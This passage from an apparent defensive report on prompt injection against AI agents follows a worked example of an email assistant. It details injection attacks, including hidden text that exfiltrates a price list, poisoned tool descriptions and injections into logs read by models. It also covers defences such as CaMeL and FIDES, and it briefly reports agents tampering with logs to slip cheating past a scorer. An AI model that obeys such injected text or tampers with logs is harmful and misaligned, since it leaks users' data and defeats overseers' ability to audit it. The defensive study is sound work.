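Other results are more encouraging. Shi and colleagues report that Progent kept agents about as useful as before. AgentCap lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 3 to 12 percentage points, and on AgentDojo it barely changed how often agents finished the user's task during an attack. When a call is refused, the agent can still look for a permitted way to finish the task.

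The evidence on Progent conflicts. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it with GPT-4o, the agent completed only 66 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 76 under AgentCap and 79 with no defence. Progent's rules often allowed only the values the model had predicted from the request, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. AgentCap is Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's own system, so an independent test would be useful.

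For routine work, I think losing a few tasks in a hundred is usually acceptable, because Priya can do those herself, whereas she can't take back a price list once it has left the company. The objection is stronger for open-ended requests. If she asks the assistant to deal with her inbox while she is on holiday, nobody can list in advance the files it will need, because they depend on emails that haven't arrived yet. Her company could let the assistant draft replies and hold them until she returns, but a supplier who needs the warehouse address today would have to ask someone else.

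## Can system design guarantee that injected text does no harm?

Even when Priya's company can't predict which files her assistant will need, it can decide in advance which actions a stranger's email must never trigger. Designers assume that the model will sometimes obey the stranger, and they build the surrounding software to block those actions when it does. Microsoft calls this a deterministic defence, because it works even though the model's behaviour is partly random. It provides a real guarantee, but only for the actions the designers defined, and only if somebody has correctly recorded where each piece of data came from and who may see it.

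### Two rules of thumb

The simplest approach is to avoid dangerous combinations of abilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending him the data. He gives the example of an MCP connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read bug reports anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. He thinks users who combine tools themselves are the most exposed, since the companies that make the tools can't protect them from the resulting risk.

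Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It allows an agent at most two of the following in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a calendar or a database. Suppose Priya's assistant could read her mail and edit the company's supplier records but could not send anything out. It would lack one part of the lethal trifecta, yet an injected email could still make it replace a supplier's bank details. Under the Rule of Two, the assistant has all three properties and requires supervision. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) welcomes the inclusion of state changes, because his lethal trifecta covers only data theft.

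The real assistant, which reads mail, searches files and sends messages, fails both tests. Meta works through a very similar email bot and describes three ways to fix it:

| What the company restricts | How | Remaining problem for Priya |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | An attacker may have broken into a trusted supplier's mailbox |
| B, private data | The assistant works without any sensitive data | It can't read her inbox or the company's files |
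| C, actions | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | She may approve a draft without reading it |

Restricting actions suits her best. Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it could research something on the web, then lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. The connection has to stay off because whatever the agent read on the web is still in its context.

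Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) later found a flaw in Meta's rule. Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, but an agent with no access to private data can still do damage if strangers can influence what it changes. For example, a stranger could get an assistant that manages a public events calendar to delete every event. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and concedes that an agent following the rule can still give the user false information.

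### Planning before reading

Both rules treat the agent as a single unit that either has an ability or lacks it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, divide the agent up instead. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to achieve this:

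| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, since no outside text comes back to the model |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Alter what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document sorted wrongly |
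| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, which a second model without tools reads | Alter the values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a whole program, which ordinary software runs | Alter values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it | Affect the first action, if the user pasted it into the prompt |

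For example, Priya asks her assistant to send today's delivery schedule to the warehouse manager. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to two calls before it opens anything, one to read the calendar and one to email the manager. A stranger who has slipped text into a calendar entry can't add a third call or a new recipient, but he can still change what the email says, so the manager might receive a false schedule.

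Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that these patterns make agents less flexible. They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, and they prefer agents that do less, but do it safely. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, they consider plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute.

### How CaMeL checks a program

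Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, and researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in it. Suppose Priya says, "Send the warehouse address to the driver named in the supplier's last email." The planning model never sees the email, so the email can't change the plan. But a second model has to read the email to find the driver's email address, and an injection can make it return the attacker's instead. The planning model would then send the warehouse address to the attacker, even though its plan matched Priya's request.

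DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) was designed to close this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a similar request. For Priya's, the program might look like this:

```
email  = get_last_email(sender = "supplier")
driver = ask_quarantined_model("Find the driver's email address", email)
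place  = find_file("warehouse address")
send_mail(to = driver, body = place)
```

1. The planning model receives only Priya's request. It writes the program in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models write well.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls itself.
3. At the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
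4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording its source and who may read it. The driver's address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before the last line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending mail. If the address is on Priya's list of trusted contacts, the mail goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter asks her first.

The injection can still put a false address into the program, but it can't hide that the address came from a stranger's text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the policies as short Python functions that the interpreter runs at each tool call. Neither model takes part in deciding whether to allow the call.

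CaMeL may also improve privacy. The planning model needs to be capable, so it will often run on an outside company's servers, but it receives only the request. The quarantined model's job is easier, so a small model on Priya's own computer could do it without her emails leaving the computer.

### How FIDES labels data

CaMeL's planning model fixes its program before the system reads anything. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent choose its steps as it goes but restricts what it may do after seeing certain data. It uses information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and enforces rules on where labelled data may go.

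Each piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent produces something new from two pieces of data x and y, the software combines their labels:

integrity(x, y) = U if x or y is U, and otherwise T

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model received, because nobody can reliably work out which parts of the input influenced the output. The output is therefore untrusted if any part of the input is untrusted, and only people who may read all of the input may read the output.

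The software then applies a rule before each tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, build on FIDES and use this rule for tools that send data d to recipients R:

allow send(R, d) only if the context and R are both T, or R ⊆ readers(d)

The assistant may send something if it decided to send it and chose the recipient before anything untrusted entered its context. Otherwise, it may send it only to people already entitled to read it. The assistant may take other consequential actions, such as deleting a file, only if it decided to do so before anything untrusted entered its context.

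### The supplier's email again

Suppose Priya's assistant runs on FIDES when the attacker in the supplier's mailbox sends his hidden instruction to mail the price list to an outside address. The company has labelled its data as follows, where Omar is Priya's colleague in purchasing:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's request | T | Anyone |
| Supplier's email | U | Priya, the supplier |
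| Warehouse address | T | Priya, Omar, the supplier |
| Price list | T | Priya, Omar |

1. Priya asks whether the supplier has confirmed the delivery date and, if so, to send the warehouse address. The context is trusted.
2. The assistant reads the email. The context becomes untrusted, and its permitted readers shrink to Priya and the supplier.
3. The model obeys the hidden instruction and looks up the price list. The software allows this, because reading a file changes nothing outside the conversation. Only Priya may read both the email and the price list, so she is now the context's only permitted reader.
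4. The model calls the mail tool to send the price list to the outside address. The context is untrusted and the recipient isn't a permitted reader, so both conditions fail and the software refuses.

If the email contains no attack, or the model ignores it, the assistant looks up the warehouse address at step 3 instead. The supplier is allowed to read both the email and the address, so the reply goes through even though the context is untrusted. The attacker, who has access to the supplier's mailbox, would also receive the reply but would learn only what the company had already decided to tell the supplier. A stricter version of the rule, which Costa and colleagues also describe, requires both conditions and would have blocked this reply.

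Once the price list is in the context, the software would also block the honest reply. Even if Priya now asked the assistant to send the price list to a new customer, the software would block the message, because it can't distinguish her request from the email's influence.

FIDES reduces this problem with variables. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, the software stores the data and gives the model only a variable name, such as "email_1.body". The model can pass that name to another tool without processing the contents, so the context stays trusted. If the task depends on what the email says, the model can query a quarantined model, as in CaMeL, or open the variable and work under the restrictions that follow.

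Sometimes the assistant needs very little information from an email. To find out whether the supplier has confirmed the date, for example, it can ask the quarantined model for a yes or no. A deceptive email can make the answer wrong, but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction or an address. A company can therefore write a policy that lets the assistant act on such an answer even though the email was untrusted.

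### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The table gives the number of attacks that really succeeded and the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it. The last column is the simple average of the four workplaces.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
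| No defence | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Labels and policy, no variables | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Variables that the model can never open | 0 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 | 46.5 |
| FIDES with the policy switched off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES stopped every attack, but the agent using it completed only about half of its tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues emphasise that the agent with FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than one with labels and a policy but no variables. That comparison fairly measures what the variables add, but a company deciding whether to install FIDES would care more about the 34-point drop from the unprotected agent.

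About 24 of those points were lost before any policy was enforced, mostly because GPT-4o confused the variables' names or made unnecessary calls. Enforcing the policy accounted for only about 11. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, made fewer such mistakes and raised the score for travel from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, so an agent built on a current one would probably lose fewer points.

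The zero in the security column excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's own check counted as successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues discounted them after looking at each case. The cases they discounted across all the agents included calls the policy had blocked, messages it permitted, and attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's actions. They also used the benchmark to choose the labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company has to guess which fields an attacker will use.

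CaMeL's designers, who include AgentDojo's first author, claim that it "effectively solves" that benchmark. According to Kolluri and colleagues, deterministic defences, including CaMeL and FIDES, reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%.

They also object to the way that cost is usually calculated. A protected agent scores nothing for a task if the policy blocks one of its actions, whereas the unprotected agent may do whatever it likes. In practice, companies don't let unprotected agents do that. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, asks the user to approve every tool call that does more than read. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

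TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

The usual comparison is between TCR@0 for the protected agent and TCR@∞ for the unprotected one. If a person may approve blocked actions, the protected agent can finish more tasks and still needs fewer approvals, because the software requests approval only for calls that break the policy. On AgentDojo, even basic labelling cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion.

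The paper's own agent, PRUDENTIA, gives the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it cut total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark whose tasks never require the agent to choose its steps from what it reads. These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve every blocked call in a successful run. They therefore measure convenience rather than how well a tired user would spot a bad request.

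### Later systems and products

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that work together. It also explains that CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's result before the tool runs, so the tool's description must specify the exact format of what it returns. AgentDojo's default descriptions don't do this. The paper calls adding these details a modest, one-time job, which seems right for a company's own tools but less so for an MCP server that somebody else maintains and changes.

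*SPA* (2026) deals with agents that keep working across many requests, and tests them on a version of AgentDojo in which later requests reuse earlier results. A note saved on Monday could contain a stranger's text, and that text must still have its label when the agent reads the note on Thursday. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it.

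Microsoft described FIDES in 2025 as research for its next generation of defences. Its products at that time relied on narrower deterministic measures. Copilot blocked the images and some of the links that attackers had used to leak data, and companies could label files so that Copilot wouldn't summarise them. In Outlook, Copilot could write an email, but the user had to send it. Each of these measures blocks a particular route for an attack, whereas FIDES tracks untrusted text through the whole task.

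### What the guarantee leaves out

FIDES guarantees that, given the labels, the software carries out no tool call that breaks the policy. The guarantee covers even attack texts that nobody has thought of yet, which no trained model or filter can ensure. It assumes that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions can be trusted, so it doesn't cover a poisoned description like the one in the invoice tool. By default, FIDES also treats the answer to the user as harmless and doesn't check it, so an image in the answer could still leak data. Costa and colleagues point out that a developer can apply the policy to answers too.

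An injection can put false information into an action that the policy allows. For example, a false account number could still reach the accounts department because the recipient is trusted. Choi and colleagues report that such data attacks succeed up to 50.0% of the time against leading agent defences, compared with at most 0.7% for injected instructions. They recommend separating trusted from untrusted data inside each tool result. FIDES can do this by labelling the sender and body of an email separately. A fake second email inside the body should then keep the body's untrusted label, but it could still fool a quarantined model that reads the body.

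**Misleading summaries.** Priya asks the assistant to send her manager a summary of her three latest emails, one of which contains an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. FIDES still sends the result, because the email affected only the text of the message. A company could require the text to be trusted as well, as Costa and colleagues suggest, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of emails from outside the company.

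**Covert channels.** FIDES controls data that moves directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent accepts a supplier's meeting only when a confidential budget is above a certain amount, the supplier learns something about the budget from the acceptance. Timing can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee deliberately. To rule out such inferences, the software would have to stop the agent from doing anything an outsider could see once it had read anything secret, which would leave it able to do few useful tasks.

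Software enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one. In EchoLeak, for example, the list of approved sites let data out. Labels can also be wrong. If the software copies them from files' sharing settings, and salary reviews have been shared too widely, the assistant may send those reviews to any employee.

A list of readers also doesn't specify what they may use the data for. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented customer profiles. The models could see a customer's age, gender, income and occupation but were not supposed to pass them on when preparing a product offer. A planted memo said that the offer required these details. When the prompt contained an explicit privacy policy, the models broke it in 40 of 90 sessions. The strictest wording prevented every violation by the two DeepSeek models but failed in 8 of 18 sessions with the Claude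 models. Nothing left the test machine, so the experiment measured only what the models tried to send. Dong and colleagues conclude that software should check the purpose and destination of each field before a call runs. This would require even more detailed policies.

The CaMeL paper says, in a passage Willison quotes, that prompt injection is not yet solved. Users have to write and maintain the security policies, and approval requests can still wear them out. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles with such policies. He nevertheless considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen, because it doesn't depend on a second AI system to catch the failures of the first.

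Sometimes Priya wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as a letter saying how to pay a bill or a list of jobs that her manager has emailed her. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks are like this, and FIDES blocks them by design because the payment would depend on untrusted text. The agent must choose its steps based on what it reads in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, so an assistant like Priya's may lose less of its usefulness than the averages suggest.

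PRUDENTIA handles these cases by letting the user endorse a document. Suppose the manager's email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential action. Without endorsement, Priya would have to approve ten separate calls. If she endorses the email, the software relabels it as trusted, and the assistant can do all ten jobs after asking her once. But endorsement also removes the protection against everything else in the email. If an attacker has hidden an eleventh job in it, she may endorse that too, so the software would need to show her the full text the model will receive.

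## What should be logged, and what can the logs show?

If Priya endorses an email with a hidden eleventh job in it, the software lets the assistant do that job too, and her company has to work out afterwards what happened. A conventional mail log would show "Priya sent mail, 10:04" whether she wrote the message herself, she asked the assistant to send it, or a stranger's email caused the assistant to send it.

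### What a useful record contains

To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to connect the sent mail to the request and to everything the model had read by then.

| Field | Entry for the stolen price list | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| User | Priya | For whom was the agent working? |
| Agent | Email assistant, version 2.3 | Which software acted, and with which settings? |
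| Request | Her question about the delivery date | Did she ask for this? |
| Retrieved content and its provenance | The supplier's email, its sender, its time of arrival | Which outside text could have influenced the model? |
| Tool call with arguments | Send mail, with the recipient and the attachment | What exactly did the agent do? |
| Policy decision | Allowed, because Priya may write to anyone | Which rule let it through? |
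| Approval | None required | Did a person see it first? |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message | Did it really happen? |

A trace identifier joins these pieces. It is a random number that the software creates when Priya's request arrives and attaches to every later log entry for that request. The mail server should record the number too, because otherwise the investigator has to match its entries with the assistant's by time.

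One trace usually covers one request, but a planted memory can affect what an assistant does weeks later. Microsoft's test assistant saved the attacker's forwarding procedure while handling one email and followed it while handling others. Each memory entry therefore needs to include the ID of the trace in which the assistant wrote it.

### Reconstructing the supplier-email attack

Suppose Priya's company learns that a competitor has its price list, and finds this trace:

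| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:03:41 | Request from Priya | Has the supplier confirmed the delivery date? |
| 2 | 10:03:44 | Read inbox | Returns email 8812, from the supplier's address |
| 3 | 10:03:52 | Search files | Searches for the current price list and finds it |
| 4 | 10:04:00 | Send mail | Price list to an outside address; allowed, no approval required |
| 5 | 10:04:05 | Answer to Priya | The date is confirmed |

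The investigator can work backwards from the sent mail:

1. The mail's trace identifier leads to entry 4. The assistant sent the message, and nobody approved it.
2. Priya's request mentions neither a price list nor the outside address.
3. A search of everything in the context finds the address in only one place, the white text of email 8812.
4. A search of other traces for the same email or address shows whether the attacker tried it on Priya's colleagues, including cases where the attack failed.
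5. The trace contains no entry for writing to memory, so the attack probably ended with the conversation.

Step 3 depends on the log containing the email's full text. If the log contains only the email's number, the investigator has to open the email itself, which may be impossible if someone has deleted it.

### What the common tracing standard records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for reporting what they do. It describes each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. All the spans of one request share a trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for model calls, searches and tool calls, and a companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers whole agents.

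| Operation | Standard fields, where available | Fields a developer has to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model, conversation identifier, amount of text | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| Search | Data source | Search phrase, documents found |
| Tool call | Tool name, description, call identifier | Arguments, result |
| Agent run | Agent's name, identifier and version | Instructions, messages |

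With only the standard fields, the trace of the theft would show that the assistant read the inbox, searched the files and sent an email, but not which email it read, what it searched for, or where it sent the price list. The standard fields for a tool call also don't record the user, the policy decision or the approval, so the developer has to add fields for those.

The tool's description is worth logging. In the case of the poisoned invoice tool, the logged descriptions would let an investigator find the day the hidden instruction first appeared.

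OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and answers out by default because they are often large and sensitive. Developers can put them in the spans, but OpenTelemetry considers this suitable mainly for systems still in testing, or where the volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules. For live systems with a lot of text or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and recording only a reference, so that the company can control access to the text separately. This would be a good option for Priya's company.

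The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release, so a company that builds its searches around the current field names may have to rewrite those searches.

### What Microsoft 365 Copilot records by default

Microsoft 365 Copilot writes audit records automatically for any organisation that has auditing switched on. According to Microsoft, they contain the user, the time, the application, the agent's identifier and version, the model, and every file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed to answer. For each resource, the record gives the type of access, any sensitivity label, and any policy that blocked it. A field called XPIADetected indicates whether Microsoft's software detected a cross-prompt injection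 in that resource.

The record lists each prompt and response by number but leaves out the wording. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators, likewise explains that the entry shows that a conversation took place and which files it involved, but not what was said. For agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft also puts only a transcript's identifier in the audit log.

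The wording of prompts and responses is usually stored outside the audit records. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) found it in separate compliance records in the user's mailbox, partly encoded. According to Microsoft, staff with the right permissions and policies can also view prompts and responses in its Purview compliance tools.

If Priya's assistant were Copilot, the audit log should therefore list the supplier's email and the price list, but the investigator would have to get her question from another system. The investigator would also have to get the outside address from the mail server, because the common fields don't include a tool call's arguments.

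### Whose name goes on the action

If the assistant uses Priya's login, the file server and the mail server record everything it does under her name, and she could lose her job over a theft she knew nothing about. A dishonest employee could also send the price list to a competitor himself and blame the assistant. Recording the assistant's identity separately shows whether it sent the file, but only the request and the retrieved text can help show whether the employee told it to.

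When the assistant uses a shared service account, the log instead omits the user who made the request. Suppose 30 of the 200 employees used the assistant that morning. The file server's log shows that the service account opened the price list, and the investigator has to work out from the timing whose request it was serving. If two requests overlapped, the timing may not be enough to identify the user. CISA lists such accountability gaps among the risks of agents.

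When Copilot opens a file for a user, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of the usual entry for a user opening a file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes this as correct, since the user never opened the file directly. But an investigator who searches only for the usual entries will miss every file that Copilot opened.

### Keeping the record intact

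An attacker who controls the assistant may also want to change the record of what it did. The surrounding software should write the log, because injected text can influence a model's account of its own actions. The log should be in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions, under an account that the assistant can't use. The patching agent in the Five Eyes guidance could clean up the firewall logs for an insider because it had permission to write to them.

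After OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned channel, and that agents had tried to tamper with logs to get cheating past a test's scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so the transcripts alone were not reliable evidence.

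Hash chaining makes later changes visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The logging software calculates a fingerprint for each entry r_i from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces end to end. If someone later rewrites Priya's request in entry 1, h_1 to h_5 no longer match.

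An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company has to regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place the attacker can't reach. If it does this every hour, the attacker can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without causing a mismatch.

A hash chain protects only the entries that the software wrote. If an entry was false when it was written, or was never created, every fingerprint will still match.

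### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Copilot's audit log had a gap of this kind until August 2025. Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file without naming it in the log if the answer didn't link to the file. He noticed the problem on 4 July while producing log entries to test a feature Pistachio was developing, which suggests that other users could trigger the gap by accident. An employee who knew about the gap could have read company files through Copilot before leaving for a competitor, and the log would not have shown which ones.

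Pistachio reports that Korman told Microsoft at once, that Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July, and that Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. According to the same post, Michael Bargury of Zenity had told Microsoft about the flaw a year earlier, so it may be much older. Office 365 for IT Pros tried a similar request after the fix and found the files in the audit record.

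The dispute is about what Microsoft owed its customers. Korman says Microsoft first told him that it assigns CVE numbers when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. He says it later explained that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", and told him on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft did not inform the affected customers or the public.

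Korman concedes that Microsoft's decision on the CVE number fits its policy for flaws with that rating. His stronger argument is that companies rely on old audit records in investigations and lawsuits, and the fix can't restore entries that Copilot never wrote. A company that cleared an employee in June 2025 because the log was empty would have reason to look again, but only if somebody told it about the flaw. Microsoft's first explanation doesn't address this, because the customer does have something to do. Korman, whose company sells security products, is the only source for Microsoft's side of the exchange, but the independent test supports his description of the fix.

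The gap also matters for injection. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction never to mention the email, which kept it out of Copilot's list of sources. A similar instruction might also have kept a file out of the audit log, though Korman tested user requests, not injected text.

Datadog Security Labs found another gap in logging. Some changes to Copilot Studio agents' settings did not produce the log entries Microsoft had documented. Companies can look for such gaps by performing a known action and checking that the expected entry appears.

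### Recognising a hijacked session

Every step in the theft of the price list was something the assistant routinely does. It reads mail, searches files and sends messages, always with valid permission. The attack through the poisoned invoice tool also used only routine, permitted actions.

A monitoring program therefore has to compare a whole session with the request and with the agent's usual behaviour. Microsoft suggests watching for new outside addresses, calls that carry more data than usual, and unusual searches. In Priya's company, the signals might look like this:

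| Signal | In an attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens a file unrelated to the request | It looks up the price list after a question about a delivery | The supplier also asked about prices |
| It writes to a new address | The attacker's address | A new customer |
| The recipient's address appears only in outside text | The address was in the hidden text | The supplier gave the driver's address |
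| A tool call contains more data than usual | Thirty invoices go out with a bank check | The tool's developer added a feature |

Each signal alone would produce too many alerts. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 sessions a day and each of the first three signals occurs in 5% of legitimate sessions. An alert on just one of them would fire about 50 times a day. If the signals were independent, all three would occur together in 0.05³ of sessions, or one in 8,000, causing one false alert every eight days. They aren't independent, because a conversation with a new customer can easily trigger all three, so false alerts would be more frequent than that.

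Microsoft Defender now raises alerts for injection attempts in Copilot that involve a risky user, session or internet address. Investigators can also search for flagged interactions and get a reference to the malicious file. Microsoft's announcement covers injections from files in SharePoint, its document-sharing service, whereas the attack on Priya arrives by email.

A flag also records only what the classifier detects, which Copilot blocks or ignores. Flagged sessions are therefore mostly failed attacks, and an email that gets past the classifier, as EchoLeak's did, leaves no flag. Flags are still useful because someone whose first email fails may send another that works.

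It is unclear how often these signals catch a hijacked session. Microsoft gives no detection or false alarm rates in either post. Its red team found that most of the agents it attacked had no way to examine a whole session, which means many companies can't look for the pattern at all.

Even a correct alert may come too late to protect the price list, which left the company 19 seconds after Priya asked her question. The company can still respond to the alert by deleting a planted memory or removing the same email from other inboxes.

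### When a model reads the logs

Nobody can read thousands of traces a day, so companies increasingly use language models to sort and summarise them. But logs contain text that attackers wrote. Someone trying to break into a website chooses the username he enters and the web address he requests, and the server records both. The detailed record of Priya's assistant is even riskier to give to a language model, because it contains the full text of the malicious email.

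In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on artificial records of network attacks. The model had to classify each record, summarise it, or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of injected instruction, each on 120 malicious records per task and defence. The table gives the average share of records for which the injection succeeded, for example by making the model call an attack harmless or leave it out.

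| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Labels that mark log fields as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% |
| Labels and a filter for suspicious words | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Labels and a fixed choice of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% |

These averages combine very different results. Two of the four kinds of instruction rarely or never worked, but text that imitated the log's structure and added a false verdict spoiled 96% of summaries without a defence, and 38% when the model could choose only from fixed answers. Without a defence, the spoiled summaries left out the attack or played it down but did not label it harmless, so a program that checked only for that label would have missed them.

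A stricter defence was not always better. False claims of authority led the model to classify 68% of attacks as harmless when it had no defence, and 15% when labels marked the fields as untrusted. Also limiting the model to a fixed set of answers raised this to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang think the model had already accepted the false claim by the time it had to choose.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found the same weakness in three commercial models. Their benchmark has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain attacks. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filters, stricter prompts and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

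An attacker can also split an instruction across several log entries. A filter that checks each entry separately finds only harmless fragments, but the model reads them together. This attack worked 76.4% of the time.

How often agents execute commands injected into logs may depend heavily on the model. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* summarises *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which planted 42 instructions in cloud logs that agents read to debug software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never executed an injected command, while Llama 3.3 70B did so up to 86.2% of the time. The attacks were written in advance, so Claude's result is only weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who adapts.

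A model that reads logs should have no tools that could act on what it finds, and ordinary code can assemble the timeline without interpreting any of the text. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend that the model cite specific fields whenever it judges an event harmless, and that its answers on serious alerts be treated only as advice. A person can then check those fields, but will still miss attacks if they read only the events the model marks as suspicious.

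### Which text caused the action

A complete log shows what the model read and what it did next, but not which text caused the action. In the trace of the theft, the outside address appears only in email 8812, which is strong evidence that the email caused the theft. If the assistant had sent the price list to Omar in purchasing, whose address appears in dozens of messages, the log would be consistent with several explanations. Asking the model why it acted doesn't show which one is right, because it would produce a plausible answer from the same context.

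An investigator can test an explanation by replaying the step. He gives the model the recorded context several times, then repeats this with the suspect passage removed, and compares how often the model calls the mail tool:

effect = P(send | full context) − P(send | context without the passage)

If the model tries to send the price list in 18 of 20 replays with the hidden text and in none of 20 without it, the hidden text very probably caused the original call. The investigator should remove only the hidden text and keep the delivery confirmation, so that as little else as possible changes. He also has to replace the tools with recorded results, or the replay may send the price list again.

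A replay provides evidence, not proof, because the original run happened only once and a replay shows only what the model tends to do. The company that supplies the model may also have changed or withdrawn it since the original run. OpenTelemetry has a field for the seed, a number that steers the model's random choices, but using the same seed only makes the same result more likely.

Removing text can also mislead. If the attacker sent two copies of an email and either would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither copy appears to be the cause. If an instruction works only in combination with a harmless document, removing the document stops the attack, so the document can appear to be the cause even though nobody tampered with it.

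### Privacy, cost and retention

A log that supports replays must contain the full text of the context, so it becomes a second copy of everything the assistant has read. If the context included a salary review that had been shared too widely, anyone who can read the log can read the review, even after the company corrects the sharing settings or deletes the original.

Detailed logs can also create work in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a record that Copilot consulted a file could lead the other side to demand the file, even if Copilot opened it only briefly during a search.

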